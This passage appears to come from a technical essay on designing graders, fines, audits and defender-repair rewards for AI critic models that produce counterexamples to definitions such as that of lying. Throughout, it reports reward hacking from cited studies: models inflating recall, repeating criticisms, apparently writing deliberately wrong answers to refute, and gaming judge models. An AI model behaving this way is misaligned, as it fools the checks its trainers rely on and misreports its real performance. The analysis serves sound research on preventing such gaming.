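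A trainer can measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap by giving the panel counterexamples that people have already rejected. If each judge accepts 47% of them and all three accept 40%, the panel is barely better than one judge. The result holds only for the kind of counterexample the critic currently writes, because training favours whatever all three judges wrongly accept.

Extra judges cost money, but they need not add much time. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring took 113 seconds per step if another model did most of it, compared with 2 seconds for a simple program. Once they let scoring run while the model being trained was still writing, their whole method lengthened each step from 156 to 196 seconds.

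Together, these checks may reject too many good cases. If a good case has a 90% chance of passing each of five checks, and the checks fail independently, it passes all five about 59% of the time. So the trainer has to decide what happens to a rejected case.

### When a rejected case costs nothing

Suppose the critic earns 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected case or for submitting nothing. Submitting a case with a chance p of acceptance earns p on average, which is never less than 0, so the critic should always submit something, however poor.

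Now let the trainer charge a fine c for each rejected case. The average payment is

p − c(1 − p).

This is positive when p(1 + c) > c, that is, when p > c/(1 + c). With a fine of 0.5, the critic should submit a case only if its chance of acceptance is above a third.

The critic's chance of acceptance isn't its chance of being right, however. If q is the chance that a case is good, Drucker and Mahowald's judge would accept it with probability 0.88q + 0.47(1 − q). A fine then has these effects:

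| Fine for rejection | Submitting pays if the chance of acceptance exceeds | Submitting pays if the chance that the case is good exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% (it always pays) |
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 67% | 48% |
| 3 | 75% | about 70% |
| 8 | 89% | It never pays |

A fine of 0.5 won't deter the critic from submitting bad cases to this judge, since even a worthless case has a 47% chance of passing. The fine must exceed 0.47/0.53, or about 0.89, for the critic to lose reward on average by submitting a case it knows is bad. It must be slightly above 2 for the critic to submit only cases that are more likely good than bad.

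A penalty for bad cases can also teach the critic to submit nothing. If most of its early cases fail, submitting nothing is the best policy, and the critic may settle on it before learning to find good cases. If every attempt at a target is blank and scores 0, training has no better attempt to reinforce.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that learning stalled in the same way for the opposite reason. One of their rewards gave nearly every attempt full marks, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect on the model. A trainer can start with no penalty and raise it as the critic improves.

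Abstaining also has to be the right answer for some targets. The trainer can include targets that have no counterexample, such as "A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself", and check that the critic abstains on them.

### Auditing what the judge accepts

Penalties for rejected cases don't apply to bad cases that the judge accepts. A person can catch some of these by rereading a random sample of the accepted cases. If the person rejects one, the critic loses its reward and receives a larger penalty.

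Let f be the share of bad cases that the judge accepts, a the share of accepted cases that people audit, c the fine for rejection and F the fine for a bad case that an audit catches. Assume for now that auditors make no mistakes. Then one of three things happens to a bad case:

- The judge rejects it, with probability 1 − f, and the critic pays c.
- The judge accepts it and nobody audits it, with probability f(1 − a), and the critic earns 1.
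- The judge accepts it and an auditor catches it, with probability fa, and the critic pays F.

On average, the bad case earns f(1 − a) − faF − c(1 − f). It stops being profitable when

F ≥ (1 − a)/a − c(1 − f)/(af).

With an audit of one case in ten and no fine for rejection, F must be at least 0.9/0.1 = 9. The judge's leniency doesn't matter here, because f cancels out. For every accepted bad case that an auditor catches, nine others go uncaught and earn 9 in total, which the fine has to cancel. With a fine of 0.5 for rejection and f = 0.47, the second term is 0.265/0.047 = 5.6, so F need only be about 3.4.

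| Share audited | F needed if rejection is free | F needed if rejection costs 0.5 and f = 47% | F needed if rejection costs 0.5 and f = 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

The last column uses the share of wrong maths answers that Zhou's judge accepted after training. The penalty for rejection has little effect once the critic has learned to avoid rejection, so if a trainer set F at 3.4 before training, bad counterexamples could soon be worth submitting again.

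Suppose a person would uphold an accepted case with probability h. With a fine of 9 and no penalty for rejection, the case earns 0.9 + 0.1[h − 9(1 − h)] on average, which equals h. It would earn the same average if a person reread every accepted case and each upheld case earned 1, but the trainer needs only a tenth of the labour.

Auditing only a tenth of accepted cases makes the reward noisy, because most bad cases still earn 1 and a few lose 9. If the critic makes eight attempts at a target and the judge accepts eight bad cases, there is a 43% chance that nobody audits any of them, and the critic then learns nothing about their faults from that group. Auditing a tenth can also take a lot of labour. Wang and colleagues' main run had 1,200 steps with a batch size of 256, or at least 307,000 pieces of writing. If a judge accepted half that many counterexamples, people would have to audit about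 15,000.

### The price of a bold case

Penalties for rejected counterexamples can also fall on good ones. Suppose a rejection subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and an accepted counterexample that auditors uphold adds 1. Even a counterexample that every auditor would uphold has a positive expected reward only if the judge accepts it more than a third of the time. Most good counterexamples are accepted often enough, since Drucker and Mahowald's judge seldom rejected one.

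But the good cases that a judge rejects may well be the most original ones. A judge model in 1963 would have had no precedent for Smith's ten coins and might have called the story contrived. If it accepted such cases a quarter of the time, the critic would lose 0.125 on average for each one it submitted. The critic would learn to submit another unhappy poker player instead, and the audits would never correct this because people reread only the cases the judge accepts.

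One remedy is to let the critic appeal a rejection to a person. The critic's total reward is then 1 if the person accepts the case and −2 if not, compared with −0.5 if it doesn't appeal. If h is the probability that the person accepts, appealing has the higher expected reward when h − 2(1 − h) > −0.5, which means h > 0.5. A critic with a strong case will therefore appeal, and people will read only the rejections that the critic rates as probably wrong. These reviewers should see the story and the definition but not the critic's argument, or the critic will learn to persuade them.

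Human auditors disagree too, as Drucker and Mahowald's raters did, so a large fine that depends on one auditor's opinion would punish many defensible cases. The trainer could impose the fine only when three auditors, working separately, all reject the case, and withdraw the reward without a fine when they split. If each auditor has an even chance of rejecting a disputed case, it would then be fined one time in eight. This takes three times as much human labour, and some bad cases will escape the fine because one auditor accepted them.

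### How trained critics have behaved

Wang and colleagues first rewarded their critic model for recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce a great many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. They then used F1, which also takes into account the share of the model's own points that matched. Late in longer training runs, the model began to repeat the same criticism. The reward for its criticisms kept rising while it got worse at picking the better answer. Wang and colleagues then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

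Penalising rejected counterexamples would not have stopped the repetition, because a judge that accepts the case of the castle guide will probably also accept one that puts the same man in a lighthouse. To catch repeats, the grader has to compare each case with those it has already accepted for the same definition. The trainer can also cap the number of rewards per definition.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the damage from a recall reward more exactly. In their task, a rule decides whether to allow a software agent's request, and a model names the features of the request that explain the decision. The researchers can compute which features matter, so they know the true score. When the reward covered only recall, the model named 7.4 features on average instead of 6.1. By the end of training, the reward had risen to 0.974, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.692. Two copies trained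 on the true score reached 0.838 and 0.905.

CriticGPT is an older example of the same tension. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and invented faults. They could adjust this balance by adding a bonus or penalty for length when choosing among the model's critiques. People who edited CriticGPT's comments reported fewer spurious problems than the model did alone. Training also reduced spurious problems, but McAleese and colleagues still called their rate "quite high". Current models are much stronger, but a trainer who rewards them for finding faults will still face that trade-off.

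CriticGPT's data collection is more useful here than its numerical results. Contractors planted bugs in code and described them, so that raters could check whether a critique had found the planted bug. Raters agreed more when they had this description. A trainer could similarly delete "to another person" from the traditional definition of lying and see whether the critic finds a counterexample like the man rehearsing in front of his mirror. If the critic finds a different fault, a person will have to judge it, and it may be better than the planted one. CriticGPT's raters occasionally preferred the model's critique to the contractor's own description of the bug.

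Reward sizes can also affect how readily a critic calls an answer wrong. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether a maths answer was correct. They first gave a reward of 0.7 for any correct judgement, then changed it to 0.8 for spotting a wrong answer and 0.6 for recognising a correct one. If w is the chance that the answer is wrong, calling it wrong has the higher expected reward when 0.8w > 0.6(1 − w), so the break-even point falls from 50% to 43%.

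The models' precision accordingly rose and their recall fell, apparently because they called an answer correct less often but were right more often when they did. When Yang and colleagues swapped the weights, the reverse happened. For a critic of definitions, these weights correspond to the rewards for finding a fault and for correctly leaving a sound definition alone.

Yang and colleagues also found a form of cheating that no check on the counterexample would catch. When they rewarded a model only for judging its own answers, it appears to have learned to write wrong answers on purpose and mark them all as wrong. This didn't happen when the model was also rewarded for correct answers. A model rewarded only for refuting its own definitions could similarly write ones that are easy to refute, such as "To lie is to speak". The simplest precaution is to use definitions that the model didn't write.

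### Testing the grader before training

A trainer can find many of a grader's weaknesses before any critic does by testing it on submissions people have already judged. Ray tested the deliberately faulty checkers this way, along with a strict version of each. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong requests to other programs and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none of the same submissions.

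Ray also added the stricter rules one at a time. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%. Adding a rule against contradictory answers left that share unchanged, and a tighter numerical tolerance then reduced it to zero. A trainer could also add the checks for counterexamples one at a time and drop any that use a lot of resources and catch nothing new.

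The bad counterexamples in such a test should cover each tactic, because an average score can hide a serious weakness against one of them. The man who misread the timetable tests whether the grader confuses one definition with another. The forged reference tests how it handles readings, and the violin dealer tests whether it notices a contradiction. The believing liar tests whether it ignores the verdict the critic states. The sleeper should pass every check, since he really is a counterexample, and cases like his would show how many rewards go to counterexamples that hardly matter.

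A test of a grader should include good counterexamples too. One widely used program in Ray's study rejected all 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A grader that rejected every counterexample would also get a perfect score on a test with only bad ones.

A trainer should also rewrite the bad cases that get through and test the grader on them again. When Ray rewrote the wrong answers that the faulty checkers had accepted, the checkers accepted every new version. The test also needs to be large. Drucker and Mahowald's sixty cases are enough to show that a judge is lenient, but measuring a 5% acceptance rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 bad cases.

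Arunkumar and colleagues give some evidence that a test like this predicts what training will do. Before training, they estimated each grader's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two submissions higher, with ties counting as half. The recall reward was too generous and had a selection error of 13%, and the model learned to exploit it. A judge model that was slightly too harsh, with an error of 9%, did no measurable harm. At the same selection error, generous graders did more damage than harsh ones.

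Drucker and Mahowald's acceptance rates imply that their judge would have a selection error of about 30% on one good and one bad case, though part of that error comes from disagreement among people. The judge is also generous, so it does poorly on both measures.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained only small models, mostly on one kind of task. The generous grader they tested did damage in all ten repetitions with different software or models, but much less than in the original run, and they couldn't explain the difference. They also note an experiment on school maths in which random grading errors did more harm when they rejected right answers than when they accepted wrong ones. Their advice to prefer a harsh grader is therefore tentative, and following it for counterexamples would further discourage bold cases.

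A test before training can include only the tricks somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed scoring model with one they kept updating on the critic's latest work. The two started out about equally accurate, but the fixed one got steadily worse as the critic changed. The trainer should therefore keep drawing new test cases from the critic's recent submissions and have people mark them. If the judge used to accept 47% of bad cases and now accepts 60%, the penalty for each one it catches has to rise from 3.4 to about 5.7.

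## Graders that pay for what a counterexample changes

The case of the man who talks in his sleep passes every check on wording, story and verdict. If a trainer wants to reward it less than the case of the actor playing the queen, the grader has to check how each case would change the definition.

The trainer can damage a good definition and reward cases that expose the damage. Alternatively, a defender can repair the definition after each case, and the grader can reward the case based on the size of the repair or on how much better the repaired definition does on other cases.

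### Planting a flaw

Put in the same form as the running definition, Sorensen's account is "To lie is to assert something when you don't believe it's true". Suppose a trainer takes this as the good definition, T₀, and replaces "assert" with "say". The result, T, is the running definition, and the critic sees only that. A case c earns the reward if:

- T(c) ≠ T₀(c), so the two versions disagree about it;
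- T₀(c) = V(c), so the intact version is right.

Both versions require that the person not believe what he says or asserts. So they disagree only when someone says something he doesn't believe without asserting it, like the actor, or asserts it without saying it, like a boy who hasn't brushed his teeth but nods when his mother asks whether he has. A grader can tell whether a case is one of these by asking whether the person said it, asserted it and believed it.

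These questions rule out several low-effort cases. The man who misread the timetable believed what he said, so neither version counts him as lying. The same goes for Martin, who believed he had locked the door, whatever the critic claims about him. The violin dealer's story contradicts itself about when he learned of the crack, but the grader answers the question about belief once and uses that answer for both versions, so the contradiction can't make their verdicts differ. When planting the flaw, the trainer also decides what "say" means. If it means "put into words", both versions count the forger as lying, and the case earns no reward.

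The condition that T₀ be right is needed because damaging a definition can improve it. If Keiser is right that the frightened witness asserts nothing, the intact definition doesn't count him as lying and the damaged one does, and most people would agree with the damaged one. A trainer who trusted T₀ would reward a false verdict. The grader still needs an independent judgment of V(c), but only for the few cases where the versions disagree.

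### Known flaws in mathematics and programming

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* tries to create false statements by dropping one hypothesis at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems, which gives 18,262 candidates. Some of these are still true or no longer make sense, so Gemini 3.1 Pro filters them and writes a checking program for each. This leaves 4,707, about a quarter.

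One theorem gives the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has √a + √b as a root, provided that none of a, b and ab is the square of a rational number. Without the condition on a, the choice a = 1 and b = 2 is a counterexample. The theorem's formula gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1, but 1 + √2 is also a root of the simpler polynomial x² − 2x − 1. Because the original theorem is true, any counterexample to the damaged version must violate the missing condition, as a = 1 does, so the checking program doesn't need the original to check one.

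A model with 4 billion parameters found counterexamples to 30% of 201 new conjectures before training and 50% afterwards. One member of the team checked 177 of the programs' decisions by hand. Of the 101 counterexamples that the programs had accepted, two (2%) were wrong, compared with 53% for Drucker and Mahowald's judge. The team found no sign of reward hacking, but one person's audit of 177 decisions can't rule out a rare trick, and the team chose areas of mathematics where a program can settle the answer.

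The programs also wrongly rejected two answers. In one, the dropped hypothesis was redundant, so the theorem was still true. The model correctly answered that there was no counterexample but received no reward. A trainer could make the same mistake by deleting "deliberately" from "To lie is to deliberately assert something you don't believe", since it's hard to see how anyone could assert something by accident.

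Accidental flaws work in the same way, as long as somebody has the correct version. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 wrong programs submitted to programming contests. For each program, a model had to find an input on which it failed. A script checked that the input met the contest's rules, and the grader compared the wrong program's output with a correct program's. The best models of early 2025 found such inputs for fewer than 9% of the programs, though the contest rating of one of them, o3-mini, implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

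Two of the benchmark's filters would be useful for definitions. Sinha and colleagues removed 58 problems because inputs generated without looking at the wrong program broke it. A trainer could likewise discard any damaged definition that a stock list of cases refutes. The running definition would be discarded, since any such list would include an actor.

Sinha and colleagues also removed 21 programs whose writers had planted the bug, perhaps to bait rivals, who earn points for breaking programs. Each program gave a wrong answer only when one unlikely number appeared in the input, and the researchers describe the malicious code as quite overt. A flaw that a trainer plants in a definition may be just as easy to spot, and a critic that learns to spot planted flaws may not get better at finding unplanted ones.

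### What known flaws don't teach

A critic trained only on damaged targets may stop recognising sound ones. Every conjecture in the mathematics experiment was false. After the team fine-tuned the model on examples of successful counterexamples, the share of 347 true theorems that it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero in all four training runs.

Reinforcement learning then reversed much of the damage, though the extent depended on the reward. One version gave a reward of 1 for a successful counterexample and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention, and the model's recognition of true theorems rose to 65%. The other gave partial credit for satisfying some of the hypotheses. Under that reward, a readable wrong answer earned at least 0.10, abstaining carried a penalty of 0.20, and recognition reached only 34%.

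The 65% is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the team counted this as a failure. Under a looser rule that took the last "true" or "false" in the answer, the untrained model scored 86% and the best trained one 69%, so the model never got back to its starting score. The score fell to zero under both rules.

A trainer who plants flaws in definitions already has sound targets to mix in, namely the intact versions.

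A harder problem is that a trainer can plant a flaw only if somebody already knows how to fix it. Before Gettier, nobody could have produced "Knowledge is justified true belief" by deleting a clause from a better theory, because nobody had one. Practice on planted flaws might still help a critic find new ones, but the critic might instead learn which clauses trainers tend to delete. After a hundred definitions in which someone had weakened "assert", it would probably submit an actor as a counterexample to any definition, whatever the concept.

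Planted flaws also don't help the trainer distinguish the actor from the sleeper. Both say something without asserting it, so both cases expose the planted flaw equally well and get the same reward. To tell them apart, the trainer has to see what repair each case leads to.

### Paying for the repair

Suppose that a defender responds to each case and the grader measures her response:

1. The critic submits a case c against the definition T.
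2. The defender changes as few words as she can to make T classify c correctly. Call the result T*.
3. The grader counts the words she deleted and the words she added. If the total is d, the critic earns d/10, up to a maximum of 1.

For the actor, the defender replaces "say" with "assert". This removes one word and adds one, so the critic earns 0.2. (Adding "seriously" instead wouldn't work, because an actor in a tragedy can be serious.) For the sleeper, she adds "deliberately", and the critic earns 0.1. For the man who misread the timetable, she changes nothing because the definition already classifies him correctly, so the critic earns nothing.

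That puts the three cases in the right order, but word counts are still a poor measure of importance. If the defender hadn't thought about writing, the forger case would make her change "say" to "say or write", which would earn 0.2, the same as the actor case.

A critic can also earn more by submitting trivial cases one at a time. If the sleeper, the sound engineer and the language student each make the defender add one adverb, together they earn 0.3, more than the actor case does. The trainer can prevent this by collecting a critic's cases against a definition and rewarding them once, based on the shortest repair that handles them all.

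The scheme goes badly wrong if the defender concedes everything. Suppose she accepts that Martin is lying, although he believes what he tells his wife. To count him as a liar, she has to delete the six words "when you don't believe it's true", which leaves "To lie is to say something". So the critic earns 0.6, three times what the actor earns. This will tend to happen with any false verdict on a clear case, because the verdict conflicts with something the definition gets right, and the defender has to remove it.

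The trainer can require T* to still classify correctly a list of agreed cases that T got right. "To lie is to say something" would then fail, because it counts telling someone the right time as lying. But a defender given the case of the man who misread the timetable might add "An honest mistake isn't a lie". That addition is true, harmless and six words long, so the critic would again earn 0.6. Asking several defenders and basing the reward on the shortest adequate repair would help if at least one of them notices that the definition needs no repair.

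A defender who concedes nothing causes the opposite problem. She always returns T unchanged, or says that by "say" she had meant "assert" all along, so the critic never gets any reward. If the defender is a model in training, its own reward will probably determine whether it concedes everything or nothing. Penalizing the model whenever the critic wins gives it an incentive to refuse every repair, while having it share the critic's reward gives it an incentive to accept them all.

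### Training a defender

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models to answer criticism, which is the defender's job, on science questions with known answers. A model answers a question and then receives a remark that challenges its answer, asks it to check, or supports it. The remark contains no scientific information. The model answers again, and its reward depends on both answers:

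| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The same numbers could also be used to reward a defender of definitions. Let q be the chance that the critic's case is good, and assume that the defender can always repair a definition that needs it. If she concedes, she earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. If she refuses, she earns 0.6(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0.6 − 0.7q. Conceding is better when q is above 1.6/2.7, or about 59%, so this reward would make her slightly stubborn.

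The second answer's accuracy, averaged over three sets of questions, rose from 38% to 51% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45% to 56% for a 9-billion-parameter one. A reward for the final answer alone barely changed how much the larger model gained from the second attempt. Xu and colleagues also varied the penalty for staying wrong. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 led to more corrections, but at 0.4 the model corrected fewer answers and abandoned more right ones. In the formula above, a penalty of 0.4 lowers the defender's threshold for conceding from 59% to 53%.

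Before training, the larger model abandoned a right answer on 2.7% of the questions. Training with the reward lowered this to 1.7%. The full system added a separate model that decided the final answer, which raised the share of corrections from 8.1% to 13.5% but also the share of abandoned right answers to 4.6%.

The remarks contained no arguments, so this is evidence that a model can learn to withstand pressure. A defender of definitions would also have to distinguish good cases from bad ones that come with persuasive arguments, and nobody could give her an answer key for that.

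### Paying for improvement

Even a sensible defender can make a definition longer without making it better. Drucker and Mahowald's definitions grew nearly ninefold in fifty rounds, and a grader that scored length would have rewarded every added clause. A grader could instead reward what the clauses achieve.

The trainer collects a list of cases on which people agree and hides it from the critic and the defender. Let A(T) be the share of these cases that T classifies correctly. After the defender responds to a case, the critic earns A(T*) − A(T).

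Suppose the list has twenty cases. Ten are lies, two of them written, and six are honest remarks. In the other four, someone says what he doesn't believe without lying: a singer in a murder ballad, a comedian, a pupil reciting a poem, and a lawyer reading a forged letter to a jury. If "say" means "put into words", the running definition is wrong about those four and right about the other sixteen.

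| Case | Revised definition | Right out of 20 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Assert" replaces "say" | 20 | 0.20 |
| Actor | "Except on stage" added | 18 | 0.10 |
| Sleeper | "Deliberately" added | 16 | 0 |
| Martin | "To lie is to say something" | 10 | −0.30 |

This does what the trainer wants. The sleeper counterexample earns no reward because the repair it prompts helps with no other case, and a false verdict lowers the critic's reward even if the defender accepts it.

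But the reward depends heavily on the defender. The actor example earns half as much if the defender only makes an exception for the stage. The sleeper example also earns 0.20 if a cleverer defender sees what is wrong and answers it with "assert".

The reward also depends on which cases are on the list, and it undervalues strange cases in general. If the trainer had included nobody who says things without asserting them, the actor would have earned nothing. A flaw that shows up in one case in 200 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a random list of 200 cases. A list of everyday claims to knowledge drawn up in 1963 would have contained few beliefs that were justified but true by luck, so Smith's ten coins might have earned Gettier nothing.

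### Critics that learned from revisions

Several teams have trained critics on what happens to the work they criticise. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming with a method called CTRL. A model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the same model revises it. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. These are the results on one set of hard problems, as shares of all programs:

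| Critic | Wrong program became right | Right program became wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9% |
| Untrained | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Trained on the reward | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

Fine-tuning made the critic fix wrong programs more often, but it increased how often the critic broke correct ones by just as much. Training with the reward made the critic fix more wrong programs and break fewer correct ones. The trained critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, raising its share of correct programs from 20.6% to 23.0%.

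In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of reward wasn't enough for maths problems. They first rewarded the critic when the revised answer was right, or when it improved on the first answer. The critic became too cautious and encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone. They then gave a reward of 1.0 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. The critic became too aggressive and led the other model to change right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

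Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for saying correctly whether the answer is right. In the second, it also earns one for the revised answer. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model got 45.7% of answers right without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained with CTRL, which rewards only revisions, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rewards differently. The critic gets 1 for a correct judgement. If it correctly judges an answer wrong, it also gets the fraction of eight revised answers that are right. It can't gain anything extra by tampering with a right answer. Averaging over eight revisions makes the reward depend less on one lucky attempt.

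Tang and colleagues first tried fine-tuning a critic on examples. Its accuracy at judging answers right or wrong rose from 52% to 81%, but the share of revised answers that were right rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Rewarding correct judgements raised that share to 18.5%, and adding the reward for revisions raised it to 21.2%. For a stronger model, the reward for revisions added about one point on the same benchmark and nothing on two others.

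A trainer could reward a critic of definitions in the same two ways. A trainer who plants the flaws knows which definitions are intact, so they can check the critic's judgement, and they can score the revision against a list of agreed cases. Tang and colleagues also removed from their training examples any critiques that gave away the answer, because otherwise a critic can be rewarded for solving the problem itself. The equivalent here is to show the defender only the story and the verdict, so that the critic can't simply tell her to write "assert".

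### When the defender would have improved anyway

All of these critics worked on tasks with answers that a program can check. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards on tasks without them, including creative writing. A judge model did the scoring in each case:

- In the outcome reward, the judge compares the text before and after revision.
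- In the critique reward, the judge rates the critique and never sees the revision.
- In the joint reward, called TAIScore, the judge sees everything. It asks whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

They then gave the same first drafts to the same writer model and varied only the feedback. The average draft scored 72.3 on a writing benchmark.

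| Feedback | Gain from revision |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on the joint reward | 2.78 |
| Critic trained on the outcome reward | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on the critique reward | 1.90 |
| Much larger untrained critic | 1.49 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| None | 0.97 |
| Joint-reward critique of a different text | 0.55 |

The writer improved its drafts by almost a point without feedback, so about a third of the gain with the best critic would have happened anyway. Similarly, a defender who rereads her definition of lying may notice that "say" is too broad, whatever case the critic sent her.

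If training compares several attempts at the same target, the improvement the defender would make without seeing a case cancels out, because all the attempts share it. It doesn't cancel if the critic can also abstain and earn 0, since even a worthless case would then earn more on average than abstaining. The trainer can fix this by asking the defender to revise the definition once without seeing any case, and rewarding the critic only for improvement beyond that.

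The joint reward did best, but the evidence for preferring it is weaker than it looks in the table. Kim and colleagues used the critics' feedback to train the writer, which scored 75.96 with the joint reward, 75.63 with the outcome reward and 75.18 with the critique reward. They seem to have trained only one writer for each reward, so some of the difference could be due to chance. People preferred the writer trained with the joint reward to the original writer on 42 of 50 prompts, but they weren't asked to compare it with the writers trained with the other two rewards.

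A judge model also has to decide whether the writing improved, and Zhou's experiment showed how a model can learn to get good ratings from such a judge. A list of cases where people already agree on whether someone lied is safer in this respect, because the grader only has to apply the revised definition to each case and compare the result with their verdict.

### Six cases about lying

The table below applies these designs, and the separate checks on quotation, readings, story and verdict, to six cases submitted against the running definition. "Say" is taken to mean "put into words". The last two columns are for the worst defender, who concedes everything, and for a grader where nobody checks whether the repairs are adequate.

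| Case | Separate checks | Planted flaw | Repair, careful defender | Repair, defender who concedes everything | Improvement, defender who concedes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor playing the queen | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Man who misread the timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Forged reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Martin, the believing liar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Violin dealer | 0, or 1 if nobody notices the contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
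| Man talking in his sleep | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The violin dealer can pass the separate checks if the two judges rely on different halves of his contradictory story. If the defender is weak, payment by repair is the worst design because it gives the most reward to cases that are simply wrong. The sleeper earns something under every design except payment by improvement. He earns nothing there only because the list had no sleep talkers and the defender chose the word "deliberately". If one of the twenty cases had been a woman muttering in her sleep, he would have earned 0.05.

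A trainer could run the separate checks first and reward improvement only on cases that pass. The checks would remove most false verdicts before a defender could accept them, and the list would keep the reward for the sleeper case small. The case of Smith's ten coins would still earn almost nothing, so the trainer might add a small flat reward for any case that passes the checks, but the sleeper case would earn that too.
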